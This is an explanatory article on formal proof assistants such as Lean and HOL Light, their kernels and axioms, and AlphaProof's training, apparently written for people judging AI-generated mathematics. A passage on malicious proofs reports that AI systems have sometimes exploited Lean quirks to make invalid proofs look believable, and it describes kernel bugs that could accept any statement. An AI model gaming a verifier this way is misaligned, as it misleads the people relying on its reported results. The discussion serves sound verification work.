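# Formal proof checkers as trusted verifiers of AI-generated mathematics

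## What a proof checker is and what its verdict covers

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. The program checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. The first one dates from 1968, and for decades most users were computer scientists, and there were few of them. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, recalls that by 2014 proof assistants had checked some of the longest proofs in mathematics but had impressed few mathematicians. Mathematicians adopted them in large numbers only with a newer system called Lean. People now also use proof assistants to check AI-generated proofs that nobody has read.

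There are now many such proofs. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof was 13 million lines long, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it took 11 days to generate. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers at once, somewhat fewer than half of them with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, reports that a sign error has since invalidated three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code. In November an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was roughly 17 million lines long.

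Anyone who referees an AI-generated proof or wants to use its result has to decide whether to believe it. Nobody can check everything they build on, so mathematicians mostly rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this habit a "trust bottleneck". An AI system has not earned that kind of trust, and its proof may be too long or too obscure for a referee to check. Instead, the proof comes with the claim "this was checked in Lean", which has an exact meaning that is narrower than it sounds.

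### One theorem, in words and in Lean

Take the theorem that the sum of two even natural numbers is even. (It has some history: in the 1950s it was among the first theorems that a computer proved.) The usual proof takes one line. If *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, then *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). In Lean the theorem and its proof can look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
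    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The sentence in words is the informal claim. The code from `theorem` up to the sign `:=` gives the theorem's name and then its formal statement: for natural numbers *m* and *n*, if *m* is even and *n* is even, then *m* + *n* is even. `Even` is defined outside these lines, in Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean mathematics uses. There, a number is `Even` if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. That definition is also part of the formal statement. If someone had defined `Even` differently, the same line of code would state a different theorem, and a reader who saw only that line would not notice. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, from more than 700 contributors.

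Everything after `by` is the proof. The two `obtain` lines take the numbers *a* and *b* out of the assumptions. The last line gives *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n* and uses `omega`, a small program that Lean users call a tactic, for the remaining arithmetic.

The elaborator, a large part of Lean, first translates these lines into a much simpler core language. It works out which kind of addition the sign `+` refers to, runs the tactics and fills in each step the author skipped. The result is a proof term, a formal object that encodes the entire proof and is usually far longer than what the author typed. The proof term then goes to the kernel, a small program that, in the words of Lean's reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". The kernel alone decides whether the proof is valid. If `omega` had a bug and produced a faulty argument, the kernel would reject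 the resulting term and the user would see an error. The elaborator and the tactics can therefore be as large and complex as their programmers like, since nobody has to trust them to get proofs right.

A proof can cite earlier theorems, whose own proofs cite others, but the chain must eventually end in definitions, the rules of the logic, and axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three axioms: the axiom of choice, a principle that treats equivalent propositions as equal, and a rule about quotients. Users can add more, and Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true. The Lean manual's chapter on axioms warns that one can prove anything from a false axiom.

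When the kernel accepts a proof, the verdict is that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used. The verdict does not cover whether the theorem is worth having. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

In *The internals of Lean*, van Doorn (2024) distinguishes proof assistants from two related kinds of software, which give weaker or different assurances, by what the user supplies and what the software returns. A computer algebra system performs calculations efficiently and is usually correct. An automated theorem prover takes a statement and either finds a proof or fails. A proof assistant takes a statement and a proof, and checks the proof. These categories now overlap, because proof assistants include plenty of automation, such as `omega`, and AI systems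 supply proofs from outside, but checking remains separate from both.

### Why the author of a proof does not matter to the kernel

Proving the theorem about even numbers required somebody to think of *a* + *b*, which is not a deep idea, but the equivalent ideas for Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But checking a finished formal proof takes no insight, however much went into finding it. The proof is a finite object and each step names the rule that licenses it, so the kernel only has to compare the step with the rule.

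Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He could run the check only after the company lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel also returns the same verdict on a proof term whether a professor, a student or a language model submits it. This makes proof assistants attractive as a filter for AI output. A language model may produce a hundred wrong proofs for each right one, but the kernel rejects the wrong ones, so they only waste some computing time. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) relied on this in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, where they used two commercial AI provers to verify cryptographic code. They write that because the Lean kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness".

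A proof checker's verdict is reliable only if its kernel has no exploitable faults and the proof reaches the kernel without interference. Interference is possible because a Lean file is also a program, and parts of it run while Lean processes it. Code in the file can change what the notation in a theorem means, or try to get a theorem accepted without the kernel checking it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed as malicious, as a precaution that implies nothing about any model's intentions. Jason Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat forum, noted that AI systems had sometimes exploited quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable when it was not, though he called this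 rare so far. People should consider a proof's origin when deciding how many other checks to run before relying on it, even though the origin doesn't affect the kernel's verdict.

Using a kernel to check a language model's proofs does not seem circular, because the two kinds of software have little in common beyond the hardware. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry about circularity and gives this answer. A language model is a statistical system that produces plausible text, while a kernel is a conventional program that applies fixed rules literally. An error in the model gives no reason to expect a matching error in the kernel. Programmers have also written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so that one can check another.

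### The main systems

De Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician, designed the first proof assistant, AUTOMATH, in 1968. He remarks in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* that Leibniz and Boole had already toyed with replacing thought by symbol manipulation, but they had no machine to do it with. By 1977 his colleague Jutting had used AUTOMATH to formalize a whole textbook on the construction of the real and complex numbers. Paulson believes that almost anything formalized since could have been done in AUTOMATH, given enough patience with its horrible notation and total lack of automation.

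Five systems matter most today.

- Lean began in 2013 as a project of Leonardo de Moura at Microsoft Research, with software verification as its first purpose. It is now the most popular system among mathematicians, and AI companies mostly write their formal proofs in it. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, has developed it since 2023.
- Isabelle/HOL grew out of Paulson's work at Cambridge in the second half of the 1980s. It serves both mathematics and the verification of software, and Paulson recommends it for readable proofs and strong automation.
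- Rocq, which went by the name Coq until 2025, comes from the French research institute INRIA. Georges Gonthier and his collaborators used it to check the four colour theorem and the odd order theorem, a long result about finite groups. It also has many users in software verification.
- HOL Light is John Harrison's system, from the 1990s. Its family of provers started with hardware, and the need to verify floating-point arithmetic pulled it into real analysis. Bernstein (2026) describes it as a checker "that has survived particularly intense audits", and points out that its library now takes in proofs that a language model translated from textbooks.
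- Metamath, which Norman Megill created in the 1990s, builds mathematics on set theory and writes out each step of a proof in full. Its rules are so few that hobbyists have written checkers for it in many programming languages.

Lean and Rocq are based on dependent type theory, Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light on a simpler type theory, and Metamath's main library on set theory. The choice of logic is rarely the weak point in a claimed proof. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about sphere packing, took about 20 work-years and used HOL Light for most of the proof and Isabelle for part of it. Using two systems was not generally seen as making the result less secure.

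### The de Bruijn criterion

Users of these systems do not have to trust most of the program. This answers the objection that proof assistants are large programs, large programs have bugs, and a buggy program may deserve no more trust than a careful referee. A proof should be checkable by a program small enough for a person to inspect. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, named this the de Bruijn criterion after the designer of AUTOMATH. The checker's size does not depend on the proof's size. A proof may fill many megabytes, but the checker only has to confirm that it follows a small number of logical rules throughout.

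Designers have met the demand in two ways. In the first, the system stores the low-level proof in full so that a separate program can check it later. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, treats this approach as the criterion proper. Lean and Rocq work this way. The second approach comes from LCF, which Robin Milner built in the 1970s, and is used in HOL Light and Isabelle. The programming language allows only the kernel's inference rules to create objects of a special data type, "theorem". The kernel therefore checks each step as it happens, and the system doesn't need to store the proof.

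A stored proof term lets anyone check the same proof with a different kernel, written by a different programmer, without running the author's code again. This is useful when the proof comes from an untrusted source and the reader wants a second check. Systems in the LCF tradition can also export proofs, but they need extra machinery to do it. Paulson regards stored proofs as a waste of memory, tens of megabytes for "giant terms that denote nothing". His objection is reasonable when the user wrote the proof and watched the system accept it.

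### The questions to ask

A small kernel determines whether a proof follows the rules, but a person who hears "this proof was checked in Lean" needs to know several other things. Buzzard, who has done much to bring mathematicians to Lean, put them as four questions in a post on Xena on 12 November 2026. A dispute over one of OpenAI's proofs in October 2026 suggests a fifth.

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
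2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?
5. Does the published paper contain the proof that Lean checked?

A machine can check whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors. Rute observed that many unsolicited AI-written proofs fail this check, so people who receive such proofs find it a useful first filter.

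Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it is supposed to prove. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof, the file still compiles, with a warning. The author may also have added an axiom, or defined and named a statement without proving it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* illustrates this last case with the false equation 2 + 2 = 5, which anyone can define and name in Lean. A program can detect all of these problems if somebody has first written the correct statement in a file the AI system cannot edit. Comparator is one such program. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, it guarantees that the submitted code proves the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's checks.

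Machine checks can provide good evidence that a kernel bug has not let a false proof through, but they cannot guarantee it. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes dated 28 July, reports a bug that could let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even under Comparator. A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, which is the argument for running two kernels. But Ramana Kumar, who found the bug, also showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Each additional kernel makes an undetected error less likely but not impossible.

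People have to judge whether the formal statement matches the informal one, because the informal one is in English and no kernel has rules for English. Buzzard gives an example that is false in Lean, though most readers would accept it at a glance as Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample, but Lean still compiles the definition without an error. A language model asked to compare the two versions may well spot the zero, but somebody would then have to verify its answer too. Mathlib contains statements of some famous problems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, that its maintainers have checked and everyone can reuse, but a new theorem that needs new definitions has no such checked statement.

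Comparing a paper with its code poses the same difficulty, but the comparison has to cover the whole proof. OpenAI released a paper and Lean code when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the code do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians who read the paper to understand the result are studying an argument that Lean never checked.

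## How a kernel decides whether a proof is valid

The theorem "if *A* and *B*, then *B* and *A*" is small enough to follow in full through both kernel designs. Lean and Rocq use proof terms, and HOL Light and Isabelle use LCF.

### Proofs as terms

In most programming languages, every expression has a type. The number 7 has the type `Nat`, for natural numbers. A function that tests whether a number is even has the type `Nat → Bool`, because it takes a natural number and returns true or false. A type checker reports an error wherever a program gives a function an input of the wrong type.

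Lean and Rocq represent a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a term, or expression, of that type. A proof of "if *P* then *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*, which is why Lean writes function types and implications with the same arrow. A proof of "for all numbers *n*, …" is a function that takes a number *n* and returns a proof of the statement for that *n*. To check a proof, the kernel checks that the term has the type that represents the statement.

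The proof in the last section used tactics, which the elaborator turns into a term. An author can also write the term directly:

```
theorem and_flip (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h : A ∧ B => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

This is a function that takes a proof `h` of "*A* and *B*". `And.right` extracts the proof of *B* from it, `And.left` extracts the proof of *A*, and `And.intro` combines them into a proof of "*B* and *A*". The elaborator fills in the propositions each function applies to, so the kernel receives the longer terms below. The kernel finds their types starting with the innermost term.

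| Term | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | `A ∧ B` | Variable: use the type declared after `fun` |
| `And.right A B` | `A ∧ B → B` | Constant: look up the type in the library, then put in *A* and *B* |
| `And.right A B h` | `B` | Application: a function of type *P* → *Q*, given a *P*, returns a *Q* |
| `And.left A B h` | `A` | Application |
| `And.intro B A` | `B → A → B ∧ A` | Constant |
| `And.intro B A (And.right A B h) (And.left A B h)` | `B ∧ A` | Application, twice |
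| `fun h : A ∧ B => …` | `A ∧ B → B ∧ A` | Function: if `h` has type *P* and the body has type *Q*, the whole has type *P* → *Q* |

The last type is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

Now suppose the author forgets to swap the two halves, and the kernel receives `And.intro B A (And.left A B h) (And.right A B h)`. The function `And.intro B A` needs a proof of *B* first, but `And.left A B h` is a proof of *A*. *A* and *B* stand for arbitrary propositions, and no rule lets the kernel treat one as the other, so it rejects the term. The kernel catches errors in much longer proofs in the same way, by finding a function that needs a proof of one statement but receives a proof of a different one.

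*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out Lean's core theory in only thirteen typing rules. The paper describes a second checker for Lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. Inductive types and quotients, discussed below, extend the core theory.

### Proof by computation

Some proofs contain almost nothing:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The term `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves that a thing is equal to itself, as in 4 = 4. The theorem has different expressions on its two sides, but the kernel accepts `rfl` as a proof because it can compute that they are equal.

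Lean builds the natural numbers from `zero` and an operation `succ`, which gives the next number, so 4 is `succ` applied four times to `zero`. The definition of addition has two equations: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* + succ *n* is succ (*a* + *n*). The kernel can use these equations as instructions:

2 + 2 → succ (2 + 1) → succ (succ (2 + 0)) → succ (succ 2)

Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become the same after unfolding definitions and computing. One of the thirteen rules says that a term of type *P* also has type *Q* whenever *P* and *Q* are definitionally equal. Since 2 + 2 computes to 4, the statements 4 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4 are definitionally equal, and a proof of the first is a proof of the second. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would remove `succ` four times from both sides, find `zero` on the left and `succ zero` on the right, and reject the proof.

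Many true equations are not definitional. For an unknown number *x*, the expression *x* + 0 computes to *x* by the first equation. But 0 + *x* doesn't compute to anything, because the equations for addition depend on whether the second number is zero or a successor, and *x* is unknown. The equation 0 + *x* = *x* is still a theorem, but it has to be proved by induction.

The kernel adds large numbers with fast built-in arithmetic rather than by counting. Carneiro lists 15 functions on natural numbers, including addition and multiplication, that it handles this way. This makes calculations with large numbers practical, but it requires extra code that has to agree with the official definitions.

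Deciding whether two expressions are definitionally equal is the hardest part of the kernel's job. Carneiro calls the worst case "galactically large", so the kernel relies on shortcuts, such as first checking whether the expressions are already identical and unfolding definitions only when it has to. This method sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. Lean's theory also permits computations that never end, so Carneiro's checker gives up after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. These limitations can make a checker reject a correct proof, but they do not make it accept a wrong one.

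How an author proves something affects whether a machine can check it. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) gives an example with the Ackermann function, whose values grow extremely fast. Nobody can prove ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by computing ack(100), but the equation is a special case of *n* − *n* = 0, which has an easy proof for all *n*. Pollack also points out that a proof term is a compressed proof. It leaves out the steps of each computation, and the checker has to redo them.

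### Inductive types and universes

The natural numbers are an inductive type. A user defines such a type by listing the ways to construct its members, here `zero` and `succ`, and the kernel generates a principle, called the recursor, for reasoning about all its members. For natural numbers this is ordinary induction, in which a statement holds for every number if it holds for `zero` and passes from *n* to succ *n*. The recursor is also used to define functions by specifying how to get a function's value at succ *n* from its value at *n*, which is how the kernel computed 2 + 2.

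Most of the logic comes from inductive types too. "And" is an inductive type with the single constructor `And.intro`, "or" has two constructors, and equality has one, which `rfl` uses. The kernel therefore needs no separate rules for these. It must inspect every new inductive type, because a carelessly defined one could make the logic contradictory. Rocq handles recursion differently and also has to check that each recursive definition terminates. Carneiro names this check as a past source of soundness bugs.

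Types themselves have types, called universes. `Prop` contains the propositions, `Type` contains ordinary types such as `Nat`, `Type 1` contains `Type`, and so on, so that no universe contains itself. This precaution goes back to Bertrand Russell's 1901 paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. According to Hales, type theory was one of two solutions mathematicians proposed in that decade, and it makes such a construction a syntax error.

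`Prop` differs from the other universes in that any two proofs of the same proposition are completely interchangeable, as the Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* states. The kernel would treat two different proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem as equal, and no later theorem could depend on which one an author had used.

### The three standard axioms

These rules do not give all of ordinary mathematics, which is why Lean has its three standard axioms. Lean's *Axioms* gives their exact form, shown here without some technical details:

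```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

Under the first, propositional extensionality, two propositions that imply each other are equal. An author who has proved two conditions equivalent can then replace one with the other anywhere.

The second axiom is about quotients. Mathematicians often treat different objects as the same, such as all numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7. In the axiom, *r* is the relation that determines which objects count as the same, and `Quot.mk r a` is the object that *a* becomes in the new type. The axiom makes related objects equal in the new type, so 4 and 11 become one object. Lean users construct many types this way, including the real numbers, according to Lean Forward's course notes. Lean has quotient types built in, but without the axiom they would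 do very little. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* observes that the built-in rules would still hold if each quotient were simply the original type. The quotient construction also implies function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

The third axiom, choice, takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member, without specifying which. It implies the usual axiom of choice, that if every *a* has some *b* related to it, then some function maps every *a* to such a *b*. Together with the other two axioms, it also implies the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. This result, Diaconescu's theorem, explains why Lean may report that a proof depends on choice when the author only argued by contradiction.

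The axioms can block computation because they come with no instructions for computing. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 gives a contrived example with the functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 0 + *x*, which are equal by function extensionality. If an author uses that equation to convert the number 0 from one type to another, the kernel gets stuck before reaching 0, even though the two types are the same. A proof by `rfl` that relied on this computation would fail, and the author would need a different proof.

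### The LCF design

Robin Milner arrived at the other design because his first system, Stanford LCF, ran out of memory. It stored proofs in full, and in 1972 it ran on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared. In his next system, Edinburgh LCF, he kept the theorems and threw away the proofs. His colleague Mike Gordon, whom Paulson quotes, compared this to a mathematics lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

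In HOL Light, a direct proof that *A* and *B* implies *B* and *A* has five lines of ordinary code in the programming language OCaml. The comment after each line shows the theorem that line returns, with `|-` separating the assumptions from the conclusion.

```
let th0 = ASSUME `A /\ B`;;      (* A /\ B |- A /\ B *)
let th1 = CONJUNCT2 th0;;        (* A /\ B |- B *)
let th2 = CONJUNCT1 th0;;        (* A /\ B |- A *)
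let th3 = CONJ th1 th2;;         (* A /\ B |- B /\ A *)
let th4 = DISCH `A /\ B` th3;;   (* |- A /\ B ==> B /\ A *)
```

The first line assumes "*A* and *B*". The next two extract *A* and *B* separately, the fourth joins them as "*B* and *A*", and the last turns the assumption into the "if" part of the theorem.

All five results have the type `thm`, for theorem, and only the kernel's functions can create objects of that type. If a programmer tried to write the theorem `|- A ==> B` directly, OCaml's type checker would reject the program. If a programmer applied `CONJUNCT1` to `th2`, the function would fail because *A* is not an "and" statement. `CONJUNCT1` and `CONJ` are convenience functions outside the kernel that call its ten primitive rules, so a mistake in them could not produce a false theorem.

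In this design, swapping `th1` and `th2` in the fourth line would cause no error. HOL Light would return the true theorem that *A* and *B* implies *A* and *B*, and the author would have to notice that it is the wrong theorem. Users normally state their goal first and let the system compare it with the result.

Isabelle has one more layer because its kernel implements a general-purpose logic in which users can define the rules of other logics. Isabelle/HOL is the most widely used of these.

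### How the designs compare

The LCF design allows a very small kernel. HOL Light's has fewer than 500 lines of code, few enough for people to check by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. Lean's kernel is considerably larger because it has to compute, compare universes, generate recursors and do fast arithmetic. But the LCF design does not guarantee a minimal kernel. Pollack complained in 1997 that higher-order unification, a procedure for making two formulas match, did not belong in Isabelle's kernel.

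The LCF design also requires trust in the programming language, because the language's type system prevents other code from creating theorems. Pollack thought that Standard ML, the language of several such systems, was perhaps too complicated for a reader to be sure of this. Paulson, who prefers the LCF design, acknowledges that a sceptic has to trust its kernel, because there is no stored proof to check independently. Pollack raised the matter again on the Isabelle mailing list in 2016, in a thread that also included Makarius (2016). Pollack noted that Coq had a stand-alone checker, coqchk, and that a separate program, HOL Zero, could check some HOL proofs, and he asked what Isabelle had.

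The logic blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) pointed out that Coq users download each other's source code and recompile it, rather than downloading the compiled files that contain the proof objects. In the blog's view, the stored proofs only make libraries load faster. Sharing source code this way works among colleagues, but less well for a proof from an untrusted source.

Checking stored proofs is reasonably fast. Lean's own kernel took 44.5 minutes to recheck Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, using one thread of a laptop processor, and Carneiro's checker took 58.8 minutes. Neither had to run any tactics. An LCF system saves that time because it has no separate checking phase, but checking a second time means rerunning every proof, including any search its tactics do. These differences are weak evidence of which design is faster overall, and nobody seems to have compared the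 two on equal terms.

The designs also fail in similar ways. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, notes that one incorrect inference function breaks an LCF kernel, just as an incorrect checker breaks a system with proof terms. Inconsistent axioms break both kinds of system.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for the verdict to be reliable. It has four layers.

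1. The logic has to be consistent. If its rules and axioms led to a contradiction, the kernel could follow them perfectly and still accept false theorems.
2. The kernel's code has to implement the logic correctly. Programmers have found soundness bugs in the kernels of both Lean and Rocq.
3. The compiler turns the kernel's source code into a program the machine can run, and the runtime system and operating system support it while it runs. Faults in any of these could change what the kernel does.
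4. The hardware has to execute the program correctly.

Lean has a tactic called `native_decide` that runs compiled code and accepts the result as proved, which is much faster than having the kernel compute it. The proof then relies on the entire compiler being correct, and Lean records this by adding a special axiom to the list of axioms the proof uses. Carneiro calls the underlying feature "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it.

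Pollack says the software that displays theorems must also be trusted. The kernel works on a data structure, whereas people read text on a screen. If the program that translates between them is wrong, a reader may see a different theorem from the one the kernel checked. He thinks users of LCF systems in particular tend to overlook this, because they regard the kernel as the only critical part.

The lower two layers are less worrying than they may seem, because anyone can run the same checker on another processor or operating system, or build it with a different compiler. Pollack considers it unlikely that a fault in the platform would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would give the same wrong answer. But a bug in the checker's own code would be present on every platform, so he recommends checkers that are simple enough to read and, as a further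 precaution, rechecking proofs with a separately written one.

By 1989, researchers had verified a complete small system, from programming language down to hardware design. Pollack thinks this kind of work makes computers more reliable but can't remove the need for trust. The proof that the system is correct would be too long for people to read, so a machine would have to check it, and trusting that machine raises the same problem. He allows that a very simple computer, which people could understand directly, might avoid this problem. Even then, the belief that the physical device behaves as designed would rest on physics and experiment.

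### What Gödel's theorem rules out

The first layer faces a different obstacle. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. Lean's logic meets both conditions, so it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove every statement.

A short list of axioms does not mean that a proof assumes little, because much of Lean's strength lies in its universes and inductive types. For example, Lean is strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, is consistent. A participant on the Lean community's chat forum remarked that if such a proof were constructive, Lean would report that it used no axioms.

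In 2019 Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if a certain extension of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. The extension adds, for every number *n*, the assumption that there are *n* inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory, and ZFC alone can't prove that any exist. Set theorists have studied these assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, but proving that there is none would require an even stronger theory.

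Carneiro's consistency proof dates from Lean 3 and does not apply directly to Lean 4, whose kernel handles certain inductive types differently. Work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro also found an error in his 2019 proof that each term has essentially one type, and he now lists that claim as a conjecture. The consistency result does not depend on it.

None of this puts Lean in a worse position than ordinary mathematics, since proving ZFC consistent also requires assuming something stronger. Many mathematicians would accept the extra assumption about inaccessible cardinals, though some may never have thought about it. Lean also does not settle questions that set theory leaves open. For example, Carneiro wrote on the same forum in 2024 that the continuum hypothesis is independent in Lean, as it is in ZFC.

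A consistent system can also prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though that axiom is then false. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, uses this example to argue that, besides knowing that Lean and the extended set theory are either both consistent or both inconsistent, one also wants to know that they prove the same theorems.

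They show this for every statement of second-order arithmetic, which can talk about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which could be stated in Lean by saying that for every *a* there is a *b* such that neither *a* + *b* nor *a* + *b* + 2 is a product of two numbers greater than 1. If somebody proved this in Lean, a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory would have to accept the conjecture, because a proof in that theory would also exist. The result doesn't cover statements about all functions on the real numbers, which second-order arithmetic can't express. Fermat's Last Theorem falls well within second-order arithmetic, and the Riemann Hypothesis can be put in a form that does too.

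## How AI systems produce proofs that a checker can accept

A kernel can reject a wrong proof, but it can't supply a better one. Because it checks proofs quickly and automatically, a program can submit millions of attempts and learn from the ones that pass. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof became the first system to reach the level of the hardest school competitions with this method. Other systems have since surpassed AlphaProof, but they still depend on the same method.

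### A proof as a sequence of moves

AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. It was modeled on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compare proving a theorem to a single-player game in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The position is what Lean shows a user partway through a proof: the available assumptions and the remaining goals. A move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new position or an error.

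In the theorem about even numbers, the opening position has the assumptions that *m* and *n* are even, and the goal `Even (m + n)`. The first `obtain` replaces the assumption about *m* with a number *a* and the equation *m* = *a* + *a*. After three lines no goal remains and the game ends. Each tactic subtracts one point, so this proof scores −3 and a shorter one would score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts. For example, a proof of "*A* and *B*" that needs three steps for *A* and ten for *B* loses ten points for those steps. This rule encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

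A tactic can be any piece of text, so there are far more options than the few dozen legal moves a chess player chooses among. A neural network with 3 billion parameters narrows the choice. Given a position, it produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position with the tactic a person used there.

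A tree search then tries the suggestions. It keeps every position it has reached, and on each pass it walks down from the theorem to a position it has not yet explored. On the way it always picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *π*(*a*) · √*N* / (*n*(*a*) + 1)

This formula is slightly simplified. *Q*(*a*) is *γ* to the power *k* − 1, where *k* is the estimated number of steps left and *γ* is a constant below 1, so a tactic that would finish the proof at once has the value 1 and slower ones have lower values. *π*(*a*) is the probability the network assigns to *a*. *N* is the number of earlier choices at this position, *n*(*a*) is the number of those that were *a*, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as the search repeats a choice, so the search eventually tries tactics it has neglected. At the new position, the network generates more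 tactics, Lean runs them, and the search updates its estimates along the path.

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the proof's steps become training data. The network learns to suggest similar tactics in similar positions, so the next search starts with better suggestions. The network does not train on failed attempts.

### Eighty million statements, many of them wrong

A prover needs many different theorems to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which is called autoformalization. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to get it started. For problems that already had an expert translation, AlphaProof then tried to prove that Gemini's version was equivalent to the expert's, and the versions that passed became new training examples. The translator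 eventually produced about 80 million formal statements from about 1 million problems, or about 80 attempts per problem.

Many of these statements were unfaithful, since even the final translator got only 60% of a test set of olympiad problems right at the first attempt. AlphaProof could train on them anyway, because a mistranslated problem can still be a true statement to prove. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school problem that asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal translation omitted the 4 and required only a number that divides 12. "3 divides 12" and "6 divides 12" are both true statements with proofs, and a program that finds either proof has practised proving things.

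If a bad translation is false, AlphaProof can prove its negation. During training, a scheduler chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove a statement. In either case, Lean's result was correct for the statement as written, which was all that training required.

Somebody who wants the answer to the candy problem also needs the formal statement to match it. Lean would accept 6 as an answer to the garbled statement as readily as 3, and its verdict would not show that 6 is wrong. A misformalization in the training set wastes a little computing time, but one in a problem that a user wants to solve makes the proof useless to them.

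The scheduler also limited the effort wasted on bad translations. It dropped statements that AlphaProof had disproved and gave low priority to those that AlphaProof proved every time or never, so most of the effort went to statements it could prove only sometimes. This main phase of training took about 80,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, compared with about 100,000 for the translation.

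### Further training on a single problem

Once trained, AlphaProof can spend more time searching for a proof of a new theorem. For each of the hardest problems, it trains again on variants of that problem written by Gemini, including simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Promising variants serve as seeds for more, and after 15 rounds there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the same training loop on the variants and the original problem together. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. As in the main training, the variants can be false or pointless, because only a proof of the original problem counts.

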